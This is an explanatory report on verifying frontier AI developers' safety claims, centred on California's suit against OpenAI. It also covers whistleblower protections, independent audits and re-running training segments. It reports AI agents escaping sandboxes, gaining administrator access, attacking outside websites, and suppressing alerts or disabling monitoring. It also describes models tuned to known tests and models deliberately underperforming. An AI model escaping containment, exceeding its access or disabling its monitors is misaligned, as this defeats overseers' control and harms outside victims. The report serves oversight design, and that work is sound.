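Attorney General Rob Bonta turned to older, more general laws. On 16 November he filed his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. One ground is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. To win on public nuisance, the state doesn't have to prove that any statement was false, because it could argue that the tests endangered the public even if OpenAI had described them accurately.

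In the introduction to its complaint, the state describes several assurances it considers misleading. The table sets them beside the state's main evidence. Some of that evidence comes from later parts of the complaint, as reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. The last column lists records that could have tested each assurance when OpenAI gave it.

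| Assurance, as the state describes it | Evidence that the state offers | Record that could have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | OpenAI ignored or missed signs of an escape for weeks, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face | A log of alerts, with the time at which somebody responded to each |
| OpenAI monitored its models robustly | OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | A list of all jobs, compared with a list of the monitored ones |
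| Sandboxes were strong enough to keep models in | Agents escaped in July, and in another attack gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems | Results of earlier attempts to break out, and logs of outgoing connections |
| OpenAI used appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI leaves out or removes the protections of its public models while it trains and tests | The settings of each run, showing which protections were on |

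The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, gives only one specific example, which is that OpenAI allegedly never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. If that is right, the failure could also breach SB 53, which makes the framework binding. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" practices, so a plaintiff can use it to pursue a breach of another statute.

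Another allegation is that OpenAI left incidents out of its public reports. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Like undeclared training runs, this is a question of coverage. All 27 public reports could be accurate and still mislead readers about how often the sandboxes failed.

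The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The penalties for both defendants would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 violations, or $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled customers. A developer can't know in advance which figure to use in the deterrence condition. OpenAI may worry more about the court orders than about the lower figure, because the orders could slow its testing.

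### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. The company said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so.

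Pusateri's answer mainly covers what OpenAI did after the attack, but the state's claim about misleading statements concerns what the company said before it. OpenAI had already acknowledged many of the events. According to Xinhua, the company said in a report of 26 August that experimental models had bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and had compromised parts of its research infrastructure. It added that the incident hadn't affected customer data, the way its products worked or their availability. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five of its customers' datasets.

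Much of the state's evidence therefore comes from OpenAI itself. Boone notes that Bonta also cited a research report in which the company found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Developers thus have a reason to stay silent, since publishing their failures helps the state sue them and saying nothing may let them escape attention. When KQED published its article, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, but other companies may have had failures they didn't disclose. A regulator could weaken the incentive to stay silent by reducing the penalty when a developer discloses a failure promptly and greatly increasing it when a developer conceals one.

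### What the records would have shown

The assurance of constant oversight is the easiest to test. An alert log with reliable timestamps would show whether the monitoring system flagged the agents in the weeks before the attack, and whether anyone responded. If nobody opened its alerts for days, the assurance was false. If it raised no alerts, the system was running but was bad at detecting escapes, and the assurance might have been literally true.

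*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions testimony to Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain the models with written instructions. A customer who reads about constant oversight probably imagines a person watching. A developer could keep complete logs of an automated monitor and still have misled that customer, so a regulator should ask who or what was watching and how quickly a human would have learned of a problem.

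The most useful check on monitoring is also one of the simplest. Without reading any code, an official can compare the list of every job that ran, kept by the software that assigns jobs to chips, with the monitoring system's list of every job it watched. Any job that is only on the first list ran unmonitored. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had not been monitoring some of its training runs.

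Evidence of a weakness doesn't by itself prove that an earlier assurance was false. OpenAI reported in October that agents could disable monitoring, but staff who described the monitoring as robust in the spring may not have known this. Under SB 53, whether they made the statement in good faith would depend on what they knew. Dated test results would help establish what they knew. If somebody had shown in April that an agent could switch off the monitor, and the company had kept calling its monitoring robust, its later statements would be hard to defend as honest.

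Sandboxes raise a similar problem, because no record can prove that a sandbox is secure. OpenAI's had a single permitted exit, and the models escaped through it using a flaw that nobody knew about. An accurate network diagram, if the company had given one to a regulator in June, would have shown only one guarded exit. Results from specialists who had tried to break out beforehand would have been more informative, especially if they included the specialists' skill level and how long they tried. Logs of outgoing connections might then have revealed the escape within minutes rather than days.

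The two sides may again agree about the facts on the last assurance in the table. OpenAI disclosed that it had turned off its filters for the July test, and its reason was sensible, because a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. A record of the settings would confirm that the filters were off. A court, with help from experts, would have to judge whether the remaining safeguards were "appropriate".

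With an incident register, a regulator could check the figures of 80 and 27. The larger number may include minor events that OpenAI didn't think worth publishing, or events it discovered only after the public reports. If the register gave the date of discovery and a short description of each incident, the regulator could tell these explanations from concealment. Monthly fingerprints of the register would reveal any later deletion. The company could still choose never to enter an incident, though in a large company several people would usually know about it.

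The Attorney General had legal power to demand such records but, by the state's account, got little from it. He served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. The state alleges that by then OpenAI had supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has shared information constructively. Privileged access is much less useful if a company can dispute each request while the evidence gets older. Unlike the European Commission, California normally has to ask a court to enforce its demands, which takes time.

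Officials would get usable records sooner if they specified them before any dispute arose. A standing duty to keep an alert log, a job list and an incident register for five years would give lawyers much less to argue about than a request for "all documents about loss of control". The duty would also protect honest companies, since a developer with complete logs could answer an accusation within days.

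One of OpenAI's public claims would have been simpler to check. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to the complaint, the company announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. During a real pause, the affected clusters would have drawn less power or done other work that the company could explain. Job lists and the chip readings described earlier could confirm this, but they wouldn't show whether staff used the time to improve the safeguards.

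### Why insiders often know first

A skipped safety stage is hard to find in records because it usually produces none. Staff who carry out a biological-weapons test leave behind questions, scores and messages, but an official will notice that these are missing only by knowing they should exist. A shortened test is even harder to detect, because it produces a genuine report and perhaps only the people who planned the full version know that half of it was left out.

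Insiders also know why people made decisions and what pressure they were under. If a log shows that a test ended after two days, an engineer can explain that it was supposed to take two weeks and that a manager cut it short to meet a launch date. Both the European and the Californian rules take intent into account, and a single message from the manager may be better evidence of intent than any signed log. An insider can tell the regulator to ask for that message.

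In July, however, an outside company, Hugging Face, was the first to detect the intrusion, and stopped it. KQED reports that this was days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Victims can notice a missing safeguard once it has caused harm outside the company. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, or if an untested model had turned out to be harmless, there would have been no victim to raise the alarm.

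General warnings from insiders may persuade lawmakers to act, but they are less useful for enforcement because they don't identify which test a developer skipped. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one of the problems they had worked on at the company was models hacking their way through the infrastructure around them. Current and former OpenAI employees have also warned publicly of a loss of control, and the Attorney General quotes them in the complaint.

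A simple calculation shows how much the number of protected insiders can matter. Suppose that n people know that a company skipped a stage, and that each independently reports it with probability q. The chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 20 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 18%. If every report leads to the maximum fine, that is more than twice the 8.3% needed to deter the large developer in the earlier European example. But if the law protects only three of the 20, and fear of dismissal cuts each of the other 17's chance of reporting to 0.2%, the chance of a report drops to about 6%, which is too low to deter the developer.

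Colleagues influence each other's decisions to report, so one person's courage can encourage others and one dismissal can silence a whole department. A company can also limit how many people know, for instance by dividing a test among teams so that none sees the whole plan. But when many people know, even a low chance of each one reporting can add up to a good chance that someone will, so a regulator has good reason to protect everyone who might know.

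### Who is protected, and where they can report

SB 53's special protection is narrower, covering employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and send them monthly updates on their reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if successful, recover lawyers' fees.

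Critics object to who that definition excludes. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who maintains a training cluster may see that a monitoring system is off, but may have no responsibility for safety incidents. A contractor hired to test a model for a month may know better than anyone that the test ended early, but isn't an employee.

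California's general labour law partly fills this gap. It protects any employee who tells a government agency about something they reasonably believe violates the law, so the cluster engineer could report a breach of SB 53 with some protection. The gap is larger for dangerous conduct that breaks no law. The July escape is an example, since SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. An engineer who reported a similar escape to the state would be covered only if they belonged to the protected group and could show reasonable grounds for believing that the danger was catastrophic.

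The EU's arrangements are broader, at least on paper. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool through which people with a professional connection to a model developer can report suspected breaches of the AI Act. They can write in any official EU language and remain anonymous, and the office can send them questions through an encrypted inbox. The tool only handles reports; protection against retaliation comes from the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The directive protects contractors, former staff, job applicants and people who work for suppliers, so it would cover the tester hired for a month.

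| | SB 53 | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, applicants and suppliers' workers |
| What they may report | Breaches of SB 53 and specific, substantial dangers from catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Official recipients | The Attorney General and federal authorities | The AI Office, through its tool, and national authorities |
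| Anonymous channel | Inside the company | At the regulator |

The difference in the last row affects what a regulator learns. An internal channel lets a company correct a mistake quickly, but it also warns the managers who may have caused it, and a report that stays inside the company does not raise the chance of a penalty. Reports made through the European tool go directly to the regulator, which can then use Article 91 to demand a particular file by name. A developer would find that much harder to evade than a general request.

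The broader European protection may not cover the people who know most. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, and an engineer in San Francisco probably can't rely on those laws against a Californian employer. SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the authorities to which an employee may report. The engineer could still send an anonymous message to regulators in Brussels, but if only a few people knew that the stage was skipped, the company might guess who wrote it.

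## Independent auditors: lessons from emissions rules and plans for AI

An outside auditor with access to a developer's files can look for a skipped test without waiting for an employee to report it. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and bills in Congress would introduce similar checks nationally. But regulators in other fields have had access, auditors and heavy penalties and still received false reports for years. Two well-documented cases from pollution control, Volkswagen's diesel cars in the United States and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, help to explain why.

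### Volkswagen's accurate test results

Every vehicle sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to *EPA*, an article on the case in the trade magazine EHS Today, a car can't get one if it has a "defeat device", which weakens its emission controls in normal driving. The agency could therefore keep a car off the market as well as fine its maker.

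Volkswagen sold diesel cars with such a device from the 2009 model year. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. About 11 million vehicles worldwide reportedly had the software.

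Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem by measuring emissions on the road. One Volkswagen exceeded the American standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). These readings did not identify the cause. The EPA and its Californian counterpart then investigated and demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained defeat devices (EPA, 2015).

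In January 2017, the US Justice Department announced that Volkswagen would plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The company had already agreed in a 2016 settlement to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly on buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners. If Volkswagen had expected to gain, say, $1 billion from the deception and to pay a total of $19 billion if caught, a 5.3% chance of detection would have been enough to deter it. The people responsible presumably thought the chance was lower, since they knew how the regulators tested cars.

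The laboratory readings were accurate because the cars met the standard during the test. But the regulators wanted to know what the cars emitted on the road, and the readings misled them about that. Unlimited power to repeat the same test would not have helped. The university's researchers had no legal powers, but they chose a better measurement, and the regulators then used their powers to get an explanation.

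AI developers can mislead an auditor in the same way, even by accident. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about what it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. They describe four ways this can happen:

- Auditors examine a developer's best-behaved model and miss a riskier one, perhaps one that only its own staff use.
- The developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
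- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, for instance when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of a program that carries out long chains of actions.
- Auditors find that the public service is secure, while thieves could still reach the machines that store the model's weights.

The closest equivalent of a road test is to examine the model that customers or staff actually use, with questions the developer can't predict. A developer that knows the questions can train the model to answer them well, much as Volkswagen's engineers prepared their cars for laboratory tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in secure environments where the developer can't observe or influence the tests.

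### Gujarat's auditors

In Gujarat, the pollution readings themselves were false, even though the rules were strict on paper. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit an annual audit. A private auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. The board also punished polluters, and in one year it cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants that later took part in an experiment.

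Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

The researchers worked with the board to try a different system. Their experiment covered all 473 plants that had to submit this kind of audit in two industrial regions. They chose about half the plants at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one for two years. In the new system, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second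 year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (fine solid particles in the air). When the engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of the plants exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The auditors seem to have invented figures low enough to pass without attracting attention by being too low. An AI regulator could look for a similar cluster of compute figures just below 10^25 FLOP.

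Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate amount compared with the usual variation in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the board tended to punish most severely. The penalties had been severe all along, but they influenced these plants more once the reports were reliable.

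Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A factory could still bribe a better-paid auditor if there were no repeat visits, and auditors known for leniency would still attract clients if they weren't assigned at random. Under the new system, auditors still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit, and about 30% of plants submitted no audit, much as before.

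The researchers caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. Audits of AI developers would differ in at least two ways. First, they would be easier to repeat, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, whereas a developer can store a model's weights and let a second team test exactly the same model. Second, there are few AI developers, so a dishonest auditor would be less likely to have a false report checked. If a regulator repeats 20% of audits, an auditor who falsifies reports on ten factories has an 89% chance of having at least one checked, compared with 36% for an auditor who falsifies reports on two AI developers. With so few audits, though, a regulator could repeat part of every one.

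### Four levels of assurance

An audit of a developer can last three weeks or several years, and readers of the report need to know which. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how confident an auditor can be and what kinds of deception the audit could have missed. They also estimated costs, but describe those estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | Deception it can withstand |
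|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with and without filters, and a few internal documents | No deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months, about $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, compute records, past incidents and staff interviews | Selective reporting of good results, but not sustained concealment |
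| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, detailed logs, full compute accounts and any relevant employee or decision | Most concealment, including large undeclared runs |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Records that reveal tampering, samples of chips and unannounced inspections | Determined fraud, including fairly small hidden runs |

At level 1, auditors query the model through an API, try to make it do dangerous things, and compare the results with the company's documents. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious conflicts between a policy and the paperwork. They mostly accept what the company tells them about its training and internal procedures. An auditor could truthfully report that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a certain ability, but a more skilful team might still find it.

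Level 2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations, look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, and check that the model under audit is the one customers use. They also read the records of release decisions and ask staff whether the records match what happened. The main limitation is that auditors examine only a sample, so they must assume that it is typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

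At level 3, auditors may examine anything the company does. They watch major training runs and releases as they happen, and software alerts them to changes that might invalidate an earlier conclusion. Someone other than the developer has to fund them. They could still miss fraud if the company had tampered with the monitoring equipment or colluded with other organisations.

At Level 4, auditors no longer assume that the monitoring works. Several teams with no shared suppliers or staff check the same company, and specialists take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Insiders can earn rewards for revealing hidden compute. This is the "treaty-grade" level, which the paper described as infeasible when it was published.

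Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily in the methods those two levels require.

### The level each claim needs

The records available at level 2 are usually enough to check a compute figure. The developer in the earlier example, which reported a utilisation of 21.3% instead of 40.4%, would struggle to explain its training logs to an auditor who had also seen its compute records. But a regulator with privileged access can demand these records without commissioning an audit, which is much cheaper for companies near the European threshold. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, so a $1 million audit would add about a seventh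 to the cost.

An auditor that depends on the developer for information needs level 3 to detect undeclared training runs. A regulator can avoid much of the expense of level 3 where cloud companies report chip-hours to it directly, so level 3 is most useful for developers that own their data centres.

Level 2 should be the minimum for safety stages. At level 1, auditors largely accept the developer's account of its own procedures, which is the claim that needs checking. Level 2 auditors can repeat tests, read their original output and question the people who ran them.

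Suppose a framework requires 20 tests and the developer has invented the results of two. An auditor who repeats five tests chosen at random has a 45% chance of including at least one of the invented results. That is far above the 8.3% chance of detection needed to deter the large European developer in the first example at the maximum fine, even if some invented results turn out to be close to the truth. If the developer chose the five tests, it could leave out the two with invented results, and the chance would be zero.

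Repeating a test shows whether the reported result is right, but not whether anyone obtained it before the release. The auditor needs dated records and interviews to establish that. Level 2 also works badly for claims about every run, such as a claim that staff monitor all training, because a sample of ten jobs could easily miss one that ran without monitoring. The comparison of job lists described earlier covers every job and costs little, so adding it to a level 2 audit would be more sensible than paying for level 3.

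A regulator can also make level 2 more reliable by punishing developers that lie to auditors and protecting employees who contradict their employer's account. These measures would probably deter an ordinary company from lying, but the regulator should aim for level 3 when a developer hopes to gain billions from an early release.

### Auditors in American laws and bills

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law otherwise resembles those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

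The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers, from January 2028, to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed the act's section on safety frameworks. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials it reasonably needs, although the developer can require the auditor to work on site and forbid taking notes or copies. The audit report must describe any material departures from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls.

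This could produce something close to a level 2 audit, but the act doesn't specify how long auditors must spend or how many tests they must repeat. It requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which is vague in a field where standards are still developing. A developer could comply by choosing an auditor that does much less work than a competitor's.

The act is better suited to safety stages than to compute claims. It makes the safety framework binding, so an auditor would have to check whether staff ran the tests the framework requires. But the duty to hire an auditor applies at the same compute and revenue thresholds as the main duties in California's SB 53. A developer that falsely reported a figure below 10^26 FLOP could avoid the audit that might have exposed the false report. The audit also does not cover the separate section on reporting critical safety incidents,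 except where the framework deals with them.

Illinois also gives its own officials less information than the auditor gets. The developer sends the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General a redacted copy of the report, and they are not entitled to an unredacted one even on request. This makes little sense for a regulator with a duty of confidentiality, because the redactions could hide a finding that a test was never run. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years, so the Attorney General might still obtain it in a lawsuit.

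Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A level 2 audit might cost about $1 million, so a developer that didn't hire an auditor might lose no money the first time. With the 45% chance of detection in the example above, a $1 million fine deters only lies worth less than $450,000.

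New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with the same maximum penalties but does not require developers to hire an auditor. Like California's SB 53, it requires them to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company could comply by describing a very limited role for third parties, and would then have to keep to that description.

California has since passed two laws about the auditors themselves. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models, and sets a date of January 2028. Under AB 1405, the same agency must set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, and unregistered firms may not offer or carry out the audits the law covers. A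 register would let the state exclude an auditor that repeatedly filed poor reports. Gujarat's board also had this power, but it wasn't enough to keep its auditors honest.

One of several proposals before Congress is the Great American AI Act, a bill from June 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, it would have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, license the organisations that audit frontier developers. The penalty would be $1 million per violation.

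The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, would also introduce independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, the first time the company has backed a federal requirement of this kind. The bill would apply to companies that invest heavily in AI research and development, which accountants can check. A developer therefore could not escape an audit by lying about its compute, as it could under the Illinois law.

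A Senate bill from September relies more on disclosure. Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford want the Federal Trade Commission to enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The commission has long pursued companies that deceive consumers, but someone would still have to find out that a disclosure was false.

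| Law or bill | Stage | Outside check on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | Yearly audit by a firm the developer chooses and pays |
| New York, RAISE Act | Law, in effect from 2027 | No audit duty; developers describe their use of third parties |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Laws, with dates in 2028 and 2029 | State designates assessors and registers auditors |
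| Great American AI Act | Federal bill, June 2026 | Audits by federally licensed organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Independent audits of the largest companies |
| Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford bill | Federal bill, September 2026 | Federal Trade Commission enforces disclosure |

A coalition of advocacy groups urged the Senate in September to make audits mandatory and independent. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), the coalition argued that under voluntary transparency, companies decide how much to disclose. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, instead considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The pace of change is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a much weaker one against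 audits like those in Illinois, where the auditor checks whether a company kept promises that it wrote itself and can revise.

### Cost, secrecy and capture

Cost is a reasonable objection for smaller companies. At the Illinois revenue threshold of $500 million, a $1 million audit would cost a developer 0.2% of its revenue, and a level 3 audit at $5 million a year would cost 1%. Either amount would be negligible for companies with tens of billions in revenue. For them, the larger burden is probably the time of senior researchers, because the people who can answer an auditor's questions are also training the next model. Auditors could save some of that time by reusing each other's work when several states ask for the same evidence.

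There is also a shortage of people who can do the work. Latham & Watkins warn that traditional auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI specialists may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. If a law required deep audits of every developer tomorrow, the audits would probably be shallow. Illinois's delay until 2028 is therefore useful, provided that auditors practise before then. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) likewise concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

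Developers also worry about leaks, since every auditor adds to the risk. The Washington Examiner reports that parts of the industry object to both the audits and the data-sharing requirements in the Great American AI Act. Auditors can reduce the risk of leaks by working on the developer's premises and letting only a few team members see the most sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could analyse some files and give the auditors only a summary.

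These precautions can make an audit less useful. An auditor who can't take notes may be unable to justify a finding in court a year later, and a summary written by the developer's AI system would itself need checking. It would be better to keep the auditor's notes in a locked room at the developer's offices and have the regulator hold a digital fingerprint of them. The developer would keep control of its secrets, and nobody could alter the notes without being detected.

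Capture is the most serious objection, because an auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to please it. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result but lets the developer switch auditors the next year, which can have much the same effect. Gujarat's old system limited how long an auditor could work for one factory, which Illinois does not, and false reports were still common.

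The problem also occurs outside India. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created a body to supervise the auditors of listed companies, but it didn't follow the recommendation of three former heads of its stock market regulator to make companies change auditors regularly.

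Brundage and colleagues propose a similar supervisory body for AI auditors that could withdraw their accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving to or from a developer. The European Commission's rule on experts' contracts in the previous 12 months has a similar purpose. Such rules are hard to apply in a small field. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared in November, one of its contributors had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California office that receives developers' incident reports.

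The Gujarat experiment supports a more direct remedy, which is to stop developers from choosing and paying their auditors. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a fee for administering its law, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. If ten developers each needed a $1 million audit, repeating a fifth of the work would add about $2 million to the $10 million total. Random assignment would work only if there were several competent auditors without ties to the developer, so at first the state might have to choose from a list of two or three. Even then, the auditor would no longer need the developer's approval to be hired again.

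## Re-running samples of a training run

An auditor can repeat a safety test in a few days, but repeating the training of a large model costs about as much as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government checking every model this way would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Re-running samples avoids most of that cost because the regulator has only a few short pieces of the run repeated. It chooses them once the developer can no longer change its records.

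This is possible because training is a long chain of small steps. At each step the software feeds the model a batch of text, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly. Developers save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights, so that they can resume after a failure. Anyone who has one checkpoint, the next batches of data, the settings and enough chips can calculate the following checkpoint. The procedure is:

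1. Before training, the developer deposits fingerprints of the data, the code and the settings with the regulator. The settings include the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, say every 100 steps, and deposits a fingerprint of each one. It keeps the files.
3. The regulator then draws some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
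4. The developer produces the checkpoints at both ends of each chosen segment, with the data used in between, and the regulator compares them with the fingerprints.
5. Somebody the regulator trusts starts from the first checkpoint, repeats the 100 steps and compares the result with the second.

Each segment ends at the checkpoint where the next begins, so a developer that alters a checkpoint to make one segment reproduce correctly will make the neighbouring segment fail. The last checkpoint must match the model that customers use, which also makes it harder to substitute a different model. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, partial re-running can check practically every property of a recorded run, including the model's architecture and training data.

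Re-running samples works very well against the false log described earlier, in which a developer reported only about half of its training steps and tokens. The real checkpoints are almost twice as far apart as the log implies, so nearly every segment would fail and a single re-run would probably expose the lie.

### From stolen models to training data

The method began as a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) observed in *Proof-of-Learning* that a thief who copies a finished model doesn't have the checkpoints that led to it. The owner could keep those checkpoints and a list of the data used at each step, and publish an encrypted, signed and dated version of these records. In a dispute, the verifier would re-run the segments where the weights changed most, because honest changes tend to be small and a forger's shortcuts are likely to cause large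 ones.

Jia and colleagues tried this on two small image-recognition networks, each trained for 200 passes through 50,000 pictures. One checkpoint per pass, which many developers save anyway, was enough to tell an honest re-run from an unrelated model. They also tested whether a run had started from random weights. One network failed that test after an average of seven training steps, and the other after a single step. A regulator would need such a test because a developer could otherwise hide the first half of a run by presenting a half-trained model as the random start. If a model was built on an earlier one, Jia and colleagues would require a record for the earlier model too.

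"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" (2021) argued that forging a training record would take at least as much work as honest training. By 2022 other researchers had shown that someone could forge a record that passed the checks with less work, partly because the person making the record could choose the starting weights and arrange the data.

A developer is also better equipped to deceive a regulator than a thief would be, because it has the true record and may be willing to spend more than the original cost of training to produce a false one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes this problem both for governments overseeing their own companies and for treaties. In Shavit's scheme, chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and governments keep a register of who owns the chips. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips,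 and the owner must supply a record of a training run that would produce each fingerprint they find. For an owner of 100,000 chips, Shavit calculated that about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run on the scale of 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end.

The scheme was only a design, and Shavit left its central part, a check of training records that nobody can fool, as an open problem. A regulator could easily adopt two of the suggestions for solving it. It could require developers to deposit their data and settings before training starts, and it could keep some of the tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a forger doesn't know which tests the record must pass.

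Choi and colleagues, who included Shavit, then built and tested several checks. To stop developers from choosing a convenient start, they calculated the random seed from a fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing one character in one document gives a different seed, and with it different starting weights and a different order of data, so a forger can't adjust the data to steer the run towards a known result.

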